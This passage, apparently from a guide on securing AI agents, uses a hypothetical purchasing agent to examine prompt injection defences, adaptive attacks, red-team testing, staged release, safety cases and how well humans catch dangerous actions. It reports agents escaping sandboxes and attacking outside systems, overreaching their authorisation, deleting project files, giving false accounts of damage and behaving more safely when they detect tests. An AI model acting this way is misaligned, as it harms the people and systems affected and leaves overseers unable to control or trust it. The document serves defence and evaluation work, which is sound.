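An agent can cause harm without breaking the limits placed on it. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes a cybersecurity exercise that the UK government's AI Security Institute ran 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, including an attempt to add malicious code to a public software project and a campaign to trick one of the project's maintainers into approving the code. The agents hadn't escaped from their sandbox, which worked as designed but allowed them to do more than the institute wanted.

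A stricter network allowlist might have prevented those actions, but some harmful actions look like legitimate work. The purchasing agent could order the wrong laptops from an approved supplier, at the agreed price and within every limit. The policy engine can't detect the mistake unless the order system records which model Maria needed. Narrower permissions allow fewer mistakes, but the agent needs some freedom to be useful.

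A wrong rule can be worse than no rule, because people rely on it. In Bradshaw's hypothetical case, the finance system automatically approved the agent's changes to suppliers' bank details. If the purchasing company had the same fault, its payment rule would offer little protection. A false account number would enter the supplier register, the policy engine would approve the payment because it matched the register, and the money would go to the attacker. The company has to protect the records its rules rely on as carefully as the rules themselves.

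A sandbox can also have flaws, and an agent may find them without an attacker's help. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may exploit vulnerabilities or find forgotten credentials that give it more access. This happened during OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, when, according to Bhushan, the models got around their isolation, exploited shared infrastructure and reached other organisations' systems. Biometric Update reports that the research organisation METR found that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had set up an unauthorised communication channel, and that around 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. They had also found working Hugging Face credentials.

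This case is a good reason to plan for an escape, although it doesn't show how often a purchasing agent would attempt one, because these agents were working on cybersecurity tasks. The company can run the sandbox on a separate machine that holds no credentials, and install security updates promptly. An agent that got out would then find no payment key there, and the limit on the bank's own computers would still apply to any payment it managed to start.

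## Hardening, testing and releasing the agent in stages

If the purchasing agent follows a planted instruction, the policy engine can refuse the payment, but it can't stop the agent from recommending the wrong supplier. Developers therefore also try to make the model harder to manipulate (hardening), and companies add filters and checks around it. These defences don't enforce a fixed rule as a payment limit does, so a company has to test how well they work before gradually giving the agent more authority.

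### Defences in and around the model

Developers train a model to resist injection by giving it tasks in which the emails, documents or web pages contain planted instructions. They reward it for finishing the user's task and ignoring those instructions. This defence needs no extra software and applies to everything the model reads, but developers can train the model only on attacks that someone has already found or generated.

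OpenAI trains a model, GPT-Red, to generate new attacks on its other models. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) explains that GPT-Red earns a reward for each attack that works, while the defending models earn one for resisting and still completing their tasks. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find stronger attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI trained this way, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, and OpenAI measured no loss of ability. That rate may not hold against other attackers, because the model had trained on GPT-Red's attacks.

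An instruction hierarchy ranks the sources of instructions so that the model follows the higher-ranked source when they conflict. For the purchasing agent, the company's standing rules come first and Maria's request second. A supplier's email should have no authority. The Five Eyes agencies recommend such a ranking, but models can still confuse the sources, and the ranking doesn't protect against false information such as a wrong account number.

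An input filter is usually a small model that rates incoming text before the agent reads it. It can examine a whole email but usually isn't given Maria's request, so it may not be able to tell whether "Please pay the deposit to the account below" is fraud or an ordinary line in an offer. An output filter examines what the agent produces, such as an email containing another supplier's prices. It can catch a leak however the attacker worded the injection, but it may miss an order for the wrong laptops because that looks like any other order.

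A second model can compare each proposed action with the user's request. If Maria asked only for a comparison of offers and the agent tries to make a payment, the checker can detect the mismatch. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend using a second agent to check new tasks against policy. The checker can miss a harmful effect if the action looks routine, and it may share weaknesses with the first model.

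### The 2025 study of 12 defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations found that published tests had greatly overstated the protection such defences give (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). They attacked 12 defences, most of which had originally been reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero. Ten were meant to stop prompt injection and two were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get a model to break its developer's rules.

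Many of the original tests used fixed attacks, a list of texts that stays the same whatever the defence does. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, in which the attacker tries a text, scores the result and uses the score to write a better one. They had three kinds of automated attack and a contest with more than 500 human participants, and chose the method most likely to work against each defence.

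| Approach | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 96–98% |
| Training on example attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Checks that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
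| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. Fixed tests overstate protection partly because designers can see the attacks in advance and may train the defence on them. The attacks also don't change when they fail, whereas a dishonest supplier can reword an email and send it again.

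The filters missed many attacks that looked like ordinary workplace messages. According to Nasr and colleagues, the filters could not have flagged these without also blocking many more harmless texts. Combining several filters didn't solve the problem either.

An adaptive attacker gets many tries at each scenario, so a 96% success rate does not mean that 96 of every 100 malicious emails would work. In one contest scenario, the MELON defence cut the share of submissions that succeeded against one model from 11.1% to 0.4%. Contestants eventually defeated every challenge, but a reduction that large would make an attack much slower.

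Attackers in the study also had advantages that a supplier might not have, including plenty of computing power and the confidence score each filter gave their text. The study tested each defence alone, without a policy engine or payment limit, and left out the benchmark's banking tasks. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks. Their results are a reason to avoid relying on any of these defences alone, but they don't justify removing them.

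### Results for newer models

Developers' own figures have improved since then. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results for several models on one prompt injection benchmark. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on the first attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. For its predecessor, Opus 4.8, the rates were 0.5% and 5.5%. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

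Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that OpenAI measured the newer GPT-6 Sol's resistance at 99.99% for direct injection and 97.13% for indirect injection. About one in 35 indirect attacks in OpenAI's test succeeded. The indirect figure matters more for the purchasing agent because suppliers reach it through documents and emails.

Results depend heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted programming environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of first attempts succeeded. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Figures from different vendors are also hard to compare. In another article, VentureBeat explains that a score of 0.963 for resisting known attacks isn't on the same scale as an adaptive attacker's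 31.5% success rate against a browser agent.

Repeated attempts help an attacker. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% after one strong attack, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% after ten and 99% after 100. The actual rates are probably lower because some scenarios resist nearly every attack while others fail quickly. A company can't assume that its own agent's tasks are among the resistant ones.

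Evaluations by outsiders are less reassuring. In May 2026, Cisco, which sells security products, published tests of 15 models from five vendors. According to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, single-message attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.7% of the time, but attacks spread over a conversation succeeded 24.7% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 3.6% and 16.2%. Three Amazon models resisted attacks spread over a conversation better than single-message attacks, so neither test can replace the other. Cisco attacked the models directly rather than through documents, so its results are most relevant to attacks by an employee, or by a supplier who exchanges several emails with the agent.

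The public contest described earlier, with 272,000 attempts, was only partly independent. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who reported its results, include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as well as staff from UK and US government AI institutes.

In a case from August 2026, a commissioned test and an outsider's attack produced very different results. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an Auto Mode that replaces permission requests with an automatic safety check. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, reports that an outside firm hired by Anthropic ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each and measured a success rate of 0.00%. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, then designed a targeted attack that never told the model to do anything harmful and in which each step looked like ordinary work. It succeeded in roughly 60% to 80%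 of trials. There were too few trials to give a precise rate, but they showed that the 0.00% did not apply to his attack.

### A test plan for the purchasing agent

None of these figures describes the purchasing company's own agent. To test it safely, the company can build a copy with a fake bank, a duplicate supplier register and a mailbox that can't send anything outside. The company then needs to run five kinds of test.

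| Test | Example | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Normal tasks | Buy twenty laptops from one of four honest suppliers | A wrong order, or a block on a legitimate step |
| Planted instructions | One offer contains hidden text about a deposit | Any payment, message or memory entry that follows the text |
| Ambiguous requests | "Order the same chairs as last time", when there were two earlier orders | The agent guesses instead of asking |
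| Failed tools | The payment tool reports an error, although the payment went through | The agent pays twice |
| Missing layers | Repeat the planted instructions with one layer switched off | More harmful actions than with every layer on |

To test whether the agent failed, ordinary software should compare the fake bank account, supplier register and outgoing mail with what they should contain. Nasr and colleagues warn that models used as judges can be unreliable because attacks may fool them too. Some tests should keep the agent's memory between sessions to catch delayed attacks.

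Suppose the company tries 200 planted instructions. None causes harm with every layer on, but three do when only the input filter is off, four when only the checking model is off, and 22 when only the policy engine is off. The policy engine is therefore the only layer that stops those 22. If switching off a layer changes nothing, the layer may be useless, or another one may catch the same attacks. Running each layer alone would show which. The company can't switch off the model's training, but it can measure how well the model resists the instructions with all the other layers off.

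Anthropic published a comparison of this kind for its browser extension, using an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts in each environment. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time with no added safeguards, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Testing the original product only as a whole would not have shown how little its safeguards contributed. Anthropic warned that a success rate of about 1% is still a meaningful risk.

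### What a clean test result means

If an agent takes no harmful action in 300 representative runs, its true rate of harmful actions could still be about 1%. At that rate, it would have a 4.9% chance of completing 300 independent runs without a harmful action (0.99³⁰⁰). Higher rates make a clean result even less likely, so the upper limit on the true rate is about 1% at 95% confidence. For an agent handling 1,000 tasks a day, a 1% rate would mean about ten harmful actions a day.

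This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of clean runs. To bring it down to one harmful action a day, the company would need about 3,000 clean runs. If it finds one harmful action in 300 runs, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%. Fixing that fault and repeating only the failed test would not bring the limit back to 1%, because the company needs to test the changed agent with a new set of runs.

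The runs must also resemble the agent's real work and differ from one another. Three hundred runs of the same laptop order would reveal little about how the agent handles orders for furniture or software licences. The 720 runs in the Auto Mode test covered only 72 scenarios, so they were not 720 independent pieces of evidence. If every repeat of a scenario gave the same result, the upper limit would be about 4% of similar scenarios, not 0.4%.

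The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* also reports no successful attacks, this time across 129 browser scenarios. The same calculation gives an upper limit of about 2.3% on the attack success rate for scenarios like those in the test. This result is good but doesn't prove that the agent is immune.

These limits don't cover an attacker who adapts, because they assume that future cases will resemble the tested ones, and an attacker looks for cases the test missed. If only one wording in 10,000 gets past the agent, a sample of 300 would probably miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it in every email. In one trial, the attacking model GPT-Red practised in a simulation and then attacked a real vending machine run by an AI agent. It achieved all three of its goals, including cutting a product's price and cancelling another customer's order.

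The company therefore also needs to test the agent with a red team, meaning people or software that attack a system with its owner's permission. The red team should know how the defences work and keep changing its approach. The company can report how many attempts and hours the team needed to cause harm. The team's failure wouldn't prove the agent secure, but the result is more convincing if the team was skilled and had plenty of time. Software alone isn't enough, because in a subset of the scenarios studied by Nasr and colleagues, automated search succeeded in only 69%, while human attackers together succeeded in all of them.

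### Why an agent may behave differently in use

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation. A model may detect a test from clues such as an invented company name or an unusually tidy mailbox, and act more safely than it would in real use. In that case, a clean result is weak evidence that the agent will handle real purchases safely.

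The purchasing company can reduce these clues by using old requests and emails, with personal details removed, and by giving its fake systems realistic names and records. It can also compare the agent's actions in the test with its actions in the first weeks of real work. If the agent asks for clarification in 20% of test tasks but only 5% of similar real ones, the company should investigate before trusting the test results.

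Behaviour can also differ simply because the test uses an empty memory, shorter tasks or different settings. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that switching on reasoning mode in xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast roughly halved the 88% success rate of attacks spread over a conversation. If the company tests its agent with reasoning on and later switches it off to save money, the test results no longer apply.

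### Releasing the agent in stages

Tests can't fully predict how the agent will behave in use, so the company should begin with work in which mistakes do little damage. The Five Eyes agencies advise using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or roll back an agent's access and autonomy. The purchasing company could use four stages. The figures below are examples, and each company has to set its own.

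| Stage | What the agent may do | Condition for moving forward | Reason to move back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Read offers and recommend a supplier | 300 recommendations without a serious error | The agent opens records it doesn't need |
| Drafts | Prepare orders, emails and payments for a person to send | 300 drafts without a harmful one, and no success by a red team | A draft follows a planted instruction |
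| Small reversible actions | Place orders up to €500 that the supplier will cancel within a day | 1,000 orders without harm, and successful test cancellations | An unauthorised order or a failed cancellation |
| Wider authority | Place orders up to €5,000 a day and make payments that the policy engine allows | Regular repeats of the tests | A harmful action, or a change of model or tools |

In the first stage, employees can choose suppliers as usual and compare their choices with the agent's. In the second, someone other than the sender should check a sample of the drafts, because the sender may not read them carefully. At 20 purchases a day, 300 cases take 15 working days and 1,000 take 50, so a manager who wants to launch the agent this quarter needs to know the sample size in advance.

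A stage without attacks is weak evidence that later stages will be safe. Criminals have little reason to attack an agent that can only recommend suppliers, so three months without fraud don't show what will happen once it can also pay them. The plan therefore requires a red-team test before the agent acts alone, and the company should repeat the test before allowing payments.

The company should write down the conditions before testing starts, so that nobody can relax them to meet a deadline. Cisco, for example, proposes a manual review for any model where the success rates of single-message and conversation attacks differ by more than 15 percentage points. Eight of the 15 models it tested exceeded that threshold. The company should also save the permissions for each stage, so that it can quickly return the agent to an earlier stage without redesigning it.

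OpenAI takes a similar approach to its own models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in sandboxes, use by employees, and release to customers. A model needs a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during research, when it is least certain how a model will behave. In August 2026, it postponed its largest planned training run while it used smaller runs to test its safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

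A release condition is useful only if someone is prepared to hold back a product that fails it. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. According to thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken and more likely to continue a task without asking for permission. The second fault is overreach, which tests only for injection would have missed.

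### The written safety case

Before each stage, someone has to decide whether the evidence is good enough, and a safety case sets out the reasons for that decision. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed it for companies that develop the most capable models, but did not include companies that build products on those models. The purchasing company can still use it.

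A safety case differs from a folder of test results because it explains how each piece of evidence supports a claim. For the risk of a fraudulent payment, the company's case could be quite short:

- **Claim:** fraud through the agent can't cost more than €35,000 before finance notices it.
- **Argument:** the bank limits payments to €5,000 a day, and finance compares all payments with orders every seven days.
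- **Evidence:** the bank refused a test payment above the limit, and finance has records of its weekly checks.
- **Assumptions:** the agent can't raise the limit, and finance can recognise a false order or account number.

This argument doesn't depend on the model resisting injection, so a new attack on the model wouldn't undermine it. A dishonest employee who could change both the supplier register and the orders might undermine it, because finance would then be comparing payments with false records. The company needs separate arguments for other harms, such as a leaked contract, which no payment limit can prevent.

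OpenAI published a proposal for safety cases on 29 September 2026. It covers reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, but not the later use of the model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* explains that the proposal has three parts:

- *Alignment training* should stop rewarding models for completing tasks in unintended ways.
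- *Containment* should keep models inside their sandboxes, which developers should test repeatedly with their own models.
- *Monitoring* should detect harmful actions and automatically pause a run if necessary.

The proposal also recommends tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested, and setting levels at which this would block further progress. OpenAI described safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. By November, it listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced. Thezvi thought the proposal would be far better than existing practice if OpenAI fully implemented it, but doubted it would be enough.

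The people who write a safety case usually want the system to go ahead, so they may overlook evidence against it. An outside reviewer has less reason to do so and may test assumptions the writers didn't question. OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October 2026 after adding safeguards. Three weeks later, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in its internal systems, according to CNA's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

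The purchasing company could hire a tester for a week and give them the safety case, the policy engine's rules and access to the test copy. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human attackers details of any defences, so that the result doesn't depend on the attackers not knowing about them. The tester should try to disprove the safety case's claims as well as manipulate the model, for example by checking whether an employee can raise the payment limit alone. The company should agree in advance that the tester will report to the finance director, who accepts the risk, as well as to the engineers who built the agent.

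## How well people catch dangerous actions

Several of the purchasing company's controls work only if a person notices that something is wrong. Finance has to recognise a fraudulent new supplier before approving the first payment, and employees have to spot a bad draft before they send it. Security specialists disagree about how far a company can rely on people to catch these problems.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners want a person to approve every high-impact action. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026) reviewed 85 papers in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*. They rated human approval "very high" in effectiveness, above every other type of defence they compared, but low in scalability. The effectiveness rating is a judgement, not a measured catch rate. They also concede that approval depends on the person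 spotting subtle changes in the agent's reasoning, which isn't always possible.

Some people who run security for large companies are more doubtful about human oversight. IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* (2026) quotes Emma Smith, Vodafone's head of information security, as saying that a human in the loop is not a long-term solution at scale and that companies rely least on controls that depend on human behaviour. Francis deSouza of Google Cloud said that having a human in the loop is too slow against attacks by agents. Smith and deSouza were discussing people who defend networks, but Smith's point about scale also applies to people who answer an agent's permission requests. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) describes human approval as common but not always advisable, and expects companies to run thousands of agents.

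Both sides could be right, because examining one payment carefully is a different task from clicking through 200 commands. Most of the measurements come from programming agents, whose users may answer dozens or hundreds of approval requests a day.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

Anthropic's Claude Code has traditionally asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 97% of these requests according to the company's August 2026 announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, and 93% according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, its engineering article from earlier that year. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex. This is approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention when they must answer many permission requests.

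The approval rate alone doesn't measure how well reviewers catch dangerous actions. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, of which ten are dangerous. A perfect reviewer rejects those ten and approves the other 99.9%. A reviewer who approves everything without reading has a rate of 100%, but lets through all ten dangerous actions.

An approval rate of 97% is just as hard to interpret. It means people refused 300 requests, which could include all ten dangerous ones or none of them. At least 290 of the refused requests were safe, and people refuse safe requests for ordinary reasons, such as preferring another approach.

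Randall Degges, of the software company Snyk, suggested a method to IT Brew that has the same problem. Companies log an AI system's decisions and have people check whether they would have made the same ones. As agreement approaches 100%, he says, companies become confident enough to remove the person. But in the example above, software that approved all 10,000 requests would agree with a perfect reviewer 99.9% of the time.

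Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of its permission requests. This suggests that many of them read plans more closely than commands. But people often reject a plan because they want something different, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they detect danger.

To measure how many dangerous actions people stop, researchers have to know which requests are dangerous. The simplest way is to plant some.

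### The test with planted commands

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a specially built environment rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it didn't run anything dangerous.

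Anthropic compared the testers' answers with those of the classifier that checks actions in Auto Mode. The published totals give this breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 89%. With more than 1,000 testers, the human figure has a margin of error of only about two percentage points.

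The breakdown also shows that the testers would have added little as a second layer. If people and the classifier missed commands independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 that the classifier allowed, but they caught only six. People and the classifier therefore tended to miss the same commands. Together they would have stopped 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone.

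About 17% of testers who saw the planted command early in a session blocked it, compared with about 5% of those who saw it after 50 or more requests. This difference fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been less careful from the start. Fatigue also can't be the whole explanation, because about five out of six testers approved the command even early in a session.

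The testers had little to lose in an artificial environment, and developers might take more care with their own work. On the other hand, knowing that someone was evaluating them could have made the testers more careful than usual. Anthropic itself described the commands as "clearly dangerous", but its announcement doesn't list them, so outsiders can't judge how easy they were to recognise.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It published the test in the August announcement that made Auto Mode the default for most individual and team customers, and it reports that business users of Auto Mode submit about 25% more code changes. Anthropic was more reserved in its earlier engineering article, where it reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had exceeded the user's authorisation. It also said there that Auto Mode was arguably a step backwards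 for anyone who reviews every action carefully. In the August announcement, Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

The announcement also compares manual approval with Auto Mode in real work. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with Auto Mode. This is weaker evidence than the planted test because users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, and those who approved actions manually may have been doing riskier work.

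### Expected catches in 10,000 requests

Applying these rates to the 10,000 requests with ten dangerous ones gives the following averages:

| Reviewer | Dangerous requests stopped | Dangerous requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewer | 10 | 0 |
| Classifier | 8.9 | 1.1 |
| Testers early in a session | 1.7 | 8.3 |
| Testers overall | 1.4 | 8.6 |
| Testers after 50 or more requests | 0.5 | 9.5 |

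If the catches are independent, someone who performs like the average tester has a 23% chance of stopping none of the ten dangerous actions. The classifier does far better but still has a 69% chance of letting at least one through. The purchasing company needs a payment limit whether it uses a person or the classifier.

The classifier also blocks some safe actions. In the earlier article, Anthropic measured a rate of 0.4% on its employees' real work, or about 40 wrongful blocks per 10,000 requests.

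Human approval may stop fewer dangerous actions than the table suggests, because many users have turned it off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had used that mode or told the program not to ask again about shell commands (text commands to the operating system). If dangerous actions were spread evenly across sessions and people caught 13.6% of them in the remaining three-quarters, they would catch about 10% overall.

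### Approval, automatic review and standing rules

People did much better in a smaller study with different tasks. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Of the 18 actions the assistant attempted, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass that nobody had requested.

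Yan compared three arrangements. Participants in the first group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions automatically and referred the rest to the participant. The third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

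| Arrangement | Participants | Requests per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when shown | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 18.0 | 60% | 40% | 142 seconds |
| Automatic review | 44 | 10.0 | 54% | 46% | 120 seconds |
| Standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 40% | 67% | 129 seconds |

Standing rules gave the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automatic review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

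Participants mostly avoided firm rules. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which meant deciding later, and then they often said yes. They had individually approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group. The clearest case is the private-information category, where a "never" rule would have blocked two overreach actions and no necessary ones, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

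The study can't show why people with standing rules approved more of what they saw. They saw only the actions referred to them under their own rules, so the 67% isn't strictly comparable with the other groups' figures. The share of overreach blocked, which covers every action, was also lowest in this group. Participants in all three groups felt similarly in control, so a company can't judge its approval process by asking employees whether they feel in control.

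The automatic-review figures reflect people's judgment more than the software's, because the model referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, who approved nearly half of them. Yan also assigned only the first participants at random, and later recruited more people for the standing-rules group alone. Among the 94 randomised participants, the gap between standing rules and action-by-action approval was slightly larger, at 25 points.

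### Why the two studies differ

Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the planted commands, while Yan's participants approved 40% of the overreach when they had to approve every action. The studies differ in several ways that could explain the gap:

- Overreach made up seven of the 18 actions in Yan's study, so participants had reason to stay alert. The testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session.
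- Yan described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. The testers had to interpret commands.
- Supervising the assistant was the participants' whole task, and they spent about eight seconds on each action. The testers were also doing programming work.
- Yan's simulated day was short. This can explain only part of the gap, since the testers did badly early in their sessions too.

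The studies also counted different things as failures. In the group that reviewed every action, 30 of the 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. This counted as overreach because the task didn't include a call, but many people would probably welcome it. Leaving out the call lowers the group's approval rate for overreach from 40% to 32%. Some of the remaining approvals may also have been deliberate, whereas testers probably had little reason to knowingly approve a clearly dangerous command. The difference in how well people noticed problems may therefore be larger than the reported difference.

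Neither study varied these conditions one at a time, so the effect of each is unknown. At the purchasing company, an employee who approves a few clearly described payments works in conditions more like those of Yan's participants, while an engineer who approves the agent's programs is in a situation more like that of Anthropic's testers.

### Why people miss dangerous actions

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permissions, about a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Another complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

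Frequent approval requests also lead people to stop reviewing altogether. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files, covering both confirmed damage and flaws that could cause it. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the agent could act without asking, often because users were tired of answering requests. One user turned off delete protection so that an agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

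These counts don't show how often approval fails, because people seldom write public reports about bad actions they stopped. Most of the reported incidents also had several causes. Zhong and colleagues blamed the model in 168 cases and the software around it in 218.

Reducing the number of requests may not be enough to help people catch more dangerous actions. In Yan's study, automatic review cut the requests from 18 to 10, but participants didn't refuse more of the overreaching ones. Both numbers are small, so the result doesn't show what would happen if a developer's requests fell from 200 to 20.

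Even a careful reader can't find a danger that an agent's approval request doesn't show. Zhong and colleagues linked 31 reports to uninformative requests. In their example, an agent asks to build a program that uses an outside package containing malicious code. The code reads the user's private login key during the build, but the user sees only an ordinary build command.

A payment request can leave out just as much. If the purchasing agent asks a finance employee to approve "€4,800, laptop deposit", the employee can't see that the account number came from an email rather than the supplier register.

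The agent's own account of its work may not alert people to damage they missed. Where the reports recorded how an agent reacted to the damage, it carried on as though nothing had happened in 68% of cases and gave a false account of events in another 11%. Someone who relies on the agent's summary to decide about its next request may therefore be misinformed.

**Time pressure.** One developer told Salerno and colleagues that with three hours until a deadline, they would read nothing, test the result and release it if it worked. Another said they often approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver. The purchasing company could have the same problem at the end of a quarter, when employees have many orders to approve and suppliers are pressing for payment. These are interviewees' own accounts, and none of these studies tested how much a deadline lowers the catch rate.

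Reviewers may lack the expertise to judge an action. A finance employee may not understand a shell command, and a programmer may not know whether suppliers normally ask for deposits. But general technical experience doesn't guarantee a good decision. Anthropic's professional testers approved most of the planted commands, while people with no software background refused most of the overreach when they saw it in plain language.

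People may also overestimate how well they understand their agents. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73% said they fully understood how their agents behaved, but in the interviews, where the researchers could ask for details, almost half described their understanding as partial or absent.

**Trust in automation.** Nearly a third of the practitioners surveyed watched an agent less closely once it had worked reliably, and 57% were more likely to grant permission if they trusted the tool or its vendor. Such trust is sensible when the next task resembles earlier ones, but a good record with honest suppliers is weak evidence of how the agent will handle an attack.

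### What people say about their own care

Surveys probably make people look more careful than they are. Among practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. If 48% of them had read carefully and recognised every dangerous command they read, they would have stopped 48%. The two groups are different people, but the gap suggests that fewer people read carefully than claim to, or that careful readers often miss dangerous commands.

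People can also approve actions they previously said they would never allow. In the survey, 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. In the standing-rules group of Yan's study, participants received requests for 56 overreach actions that they had said beforehand the assistant should never take, and they approved 24 of them.

The purchasing company therefore shouldn't accept an employee's promise to check every payment as evidence that the checks work.

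### When people do well

People seem to be better at spotting danger when a request stands out. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% said they paid closer attention to requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. One interviewee's agent asked to delete the entire C drive, though it was supposed to be working in a confined environment. He questions such requests, and if a deletion is justified, he prefers to do it himself. In Yan's study, 27 of the 34 people who approved every action refused to let the assistant post publicly that they were travelling, which had an easily understood consequence and wasn't needed for the task.

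Knowing the task also helps. Two-thirds of the practitioners said they were less likely to approve a request that didn't match what they had asked for. Maria asked for twenty laptops, so she is well placed to notice an order for 200. A finance employee who never saw her request could easily approve that order, but might notice an unfamiliar bank account that means nothing to Maria. The company would benefit more from having two people each check what they know than from having both read the agent's summary.

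These findings support sending a small number of requests, written in plain language, to someone who knows what should happen and has time to check. They also support showing the actual effect of each action. For example, a payment request can show whether the account number matches the supplier register. The reviewer must be able to refuse without causing a crisis, or they may approve an action just to meet a deadline.

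None of these studies measured how well people perform when all these conditions hold, so the purchasing company would have to test its own approvals. It could occasionally slip in a fraudulent payment request that the bank will never receive. A few such tests would give only a rough estimate. If finance stopped 12 of 20, its true catch rate for requests like those could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%.

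## Choosing which actions a person approves, and how

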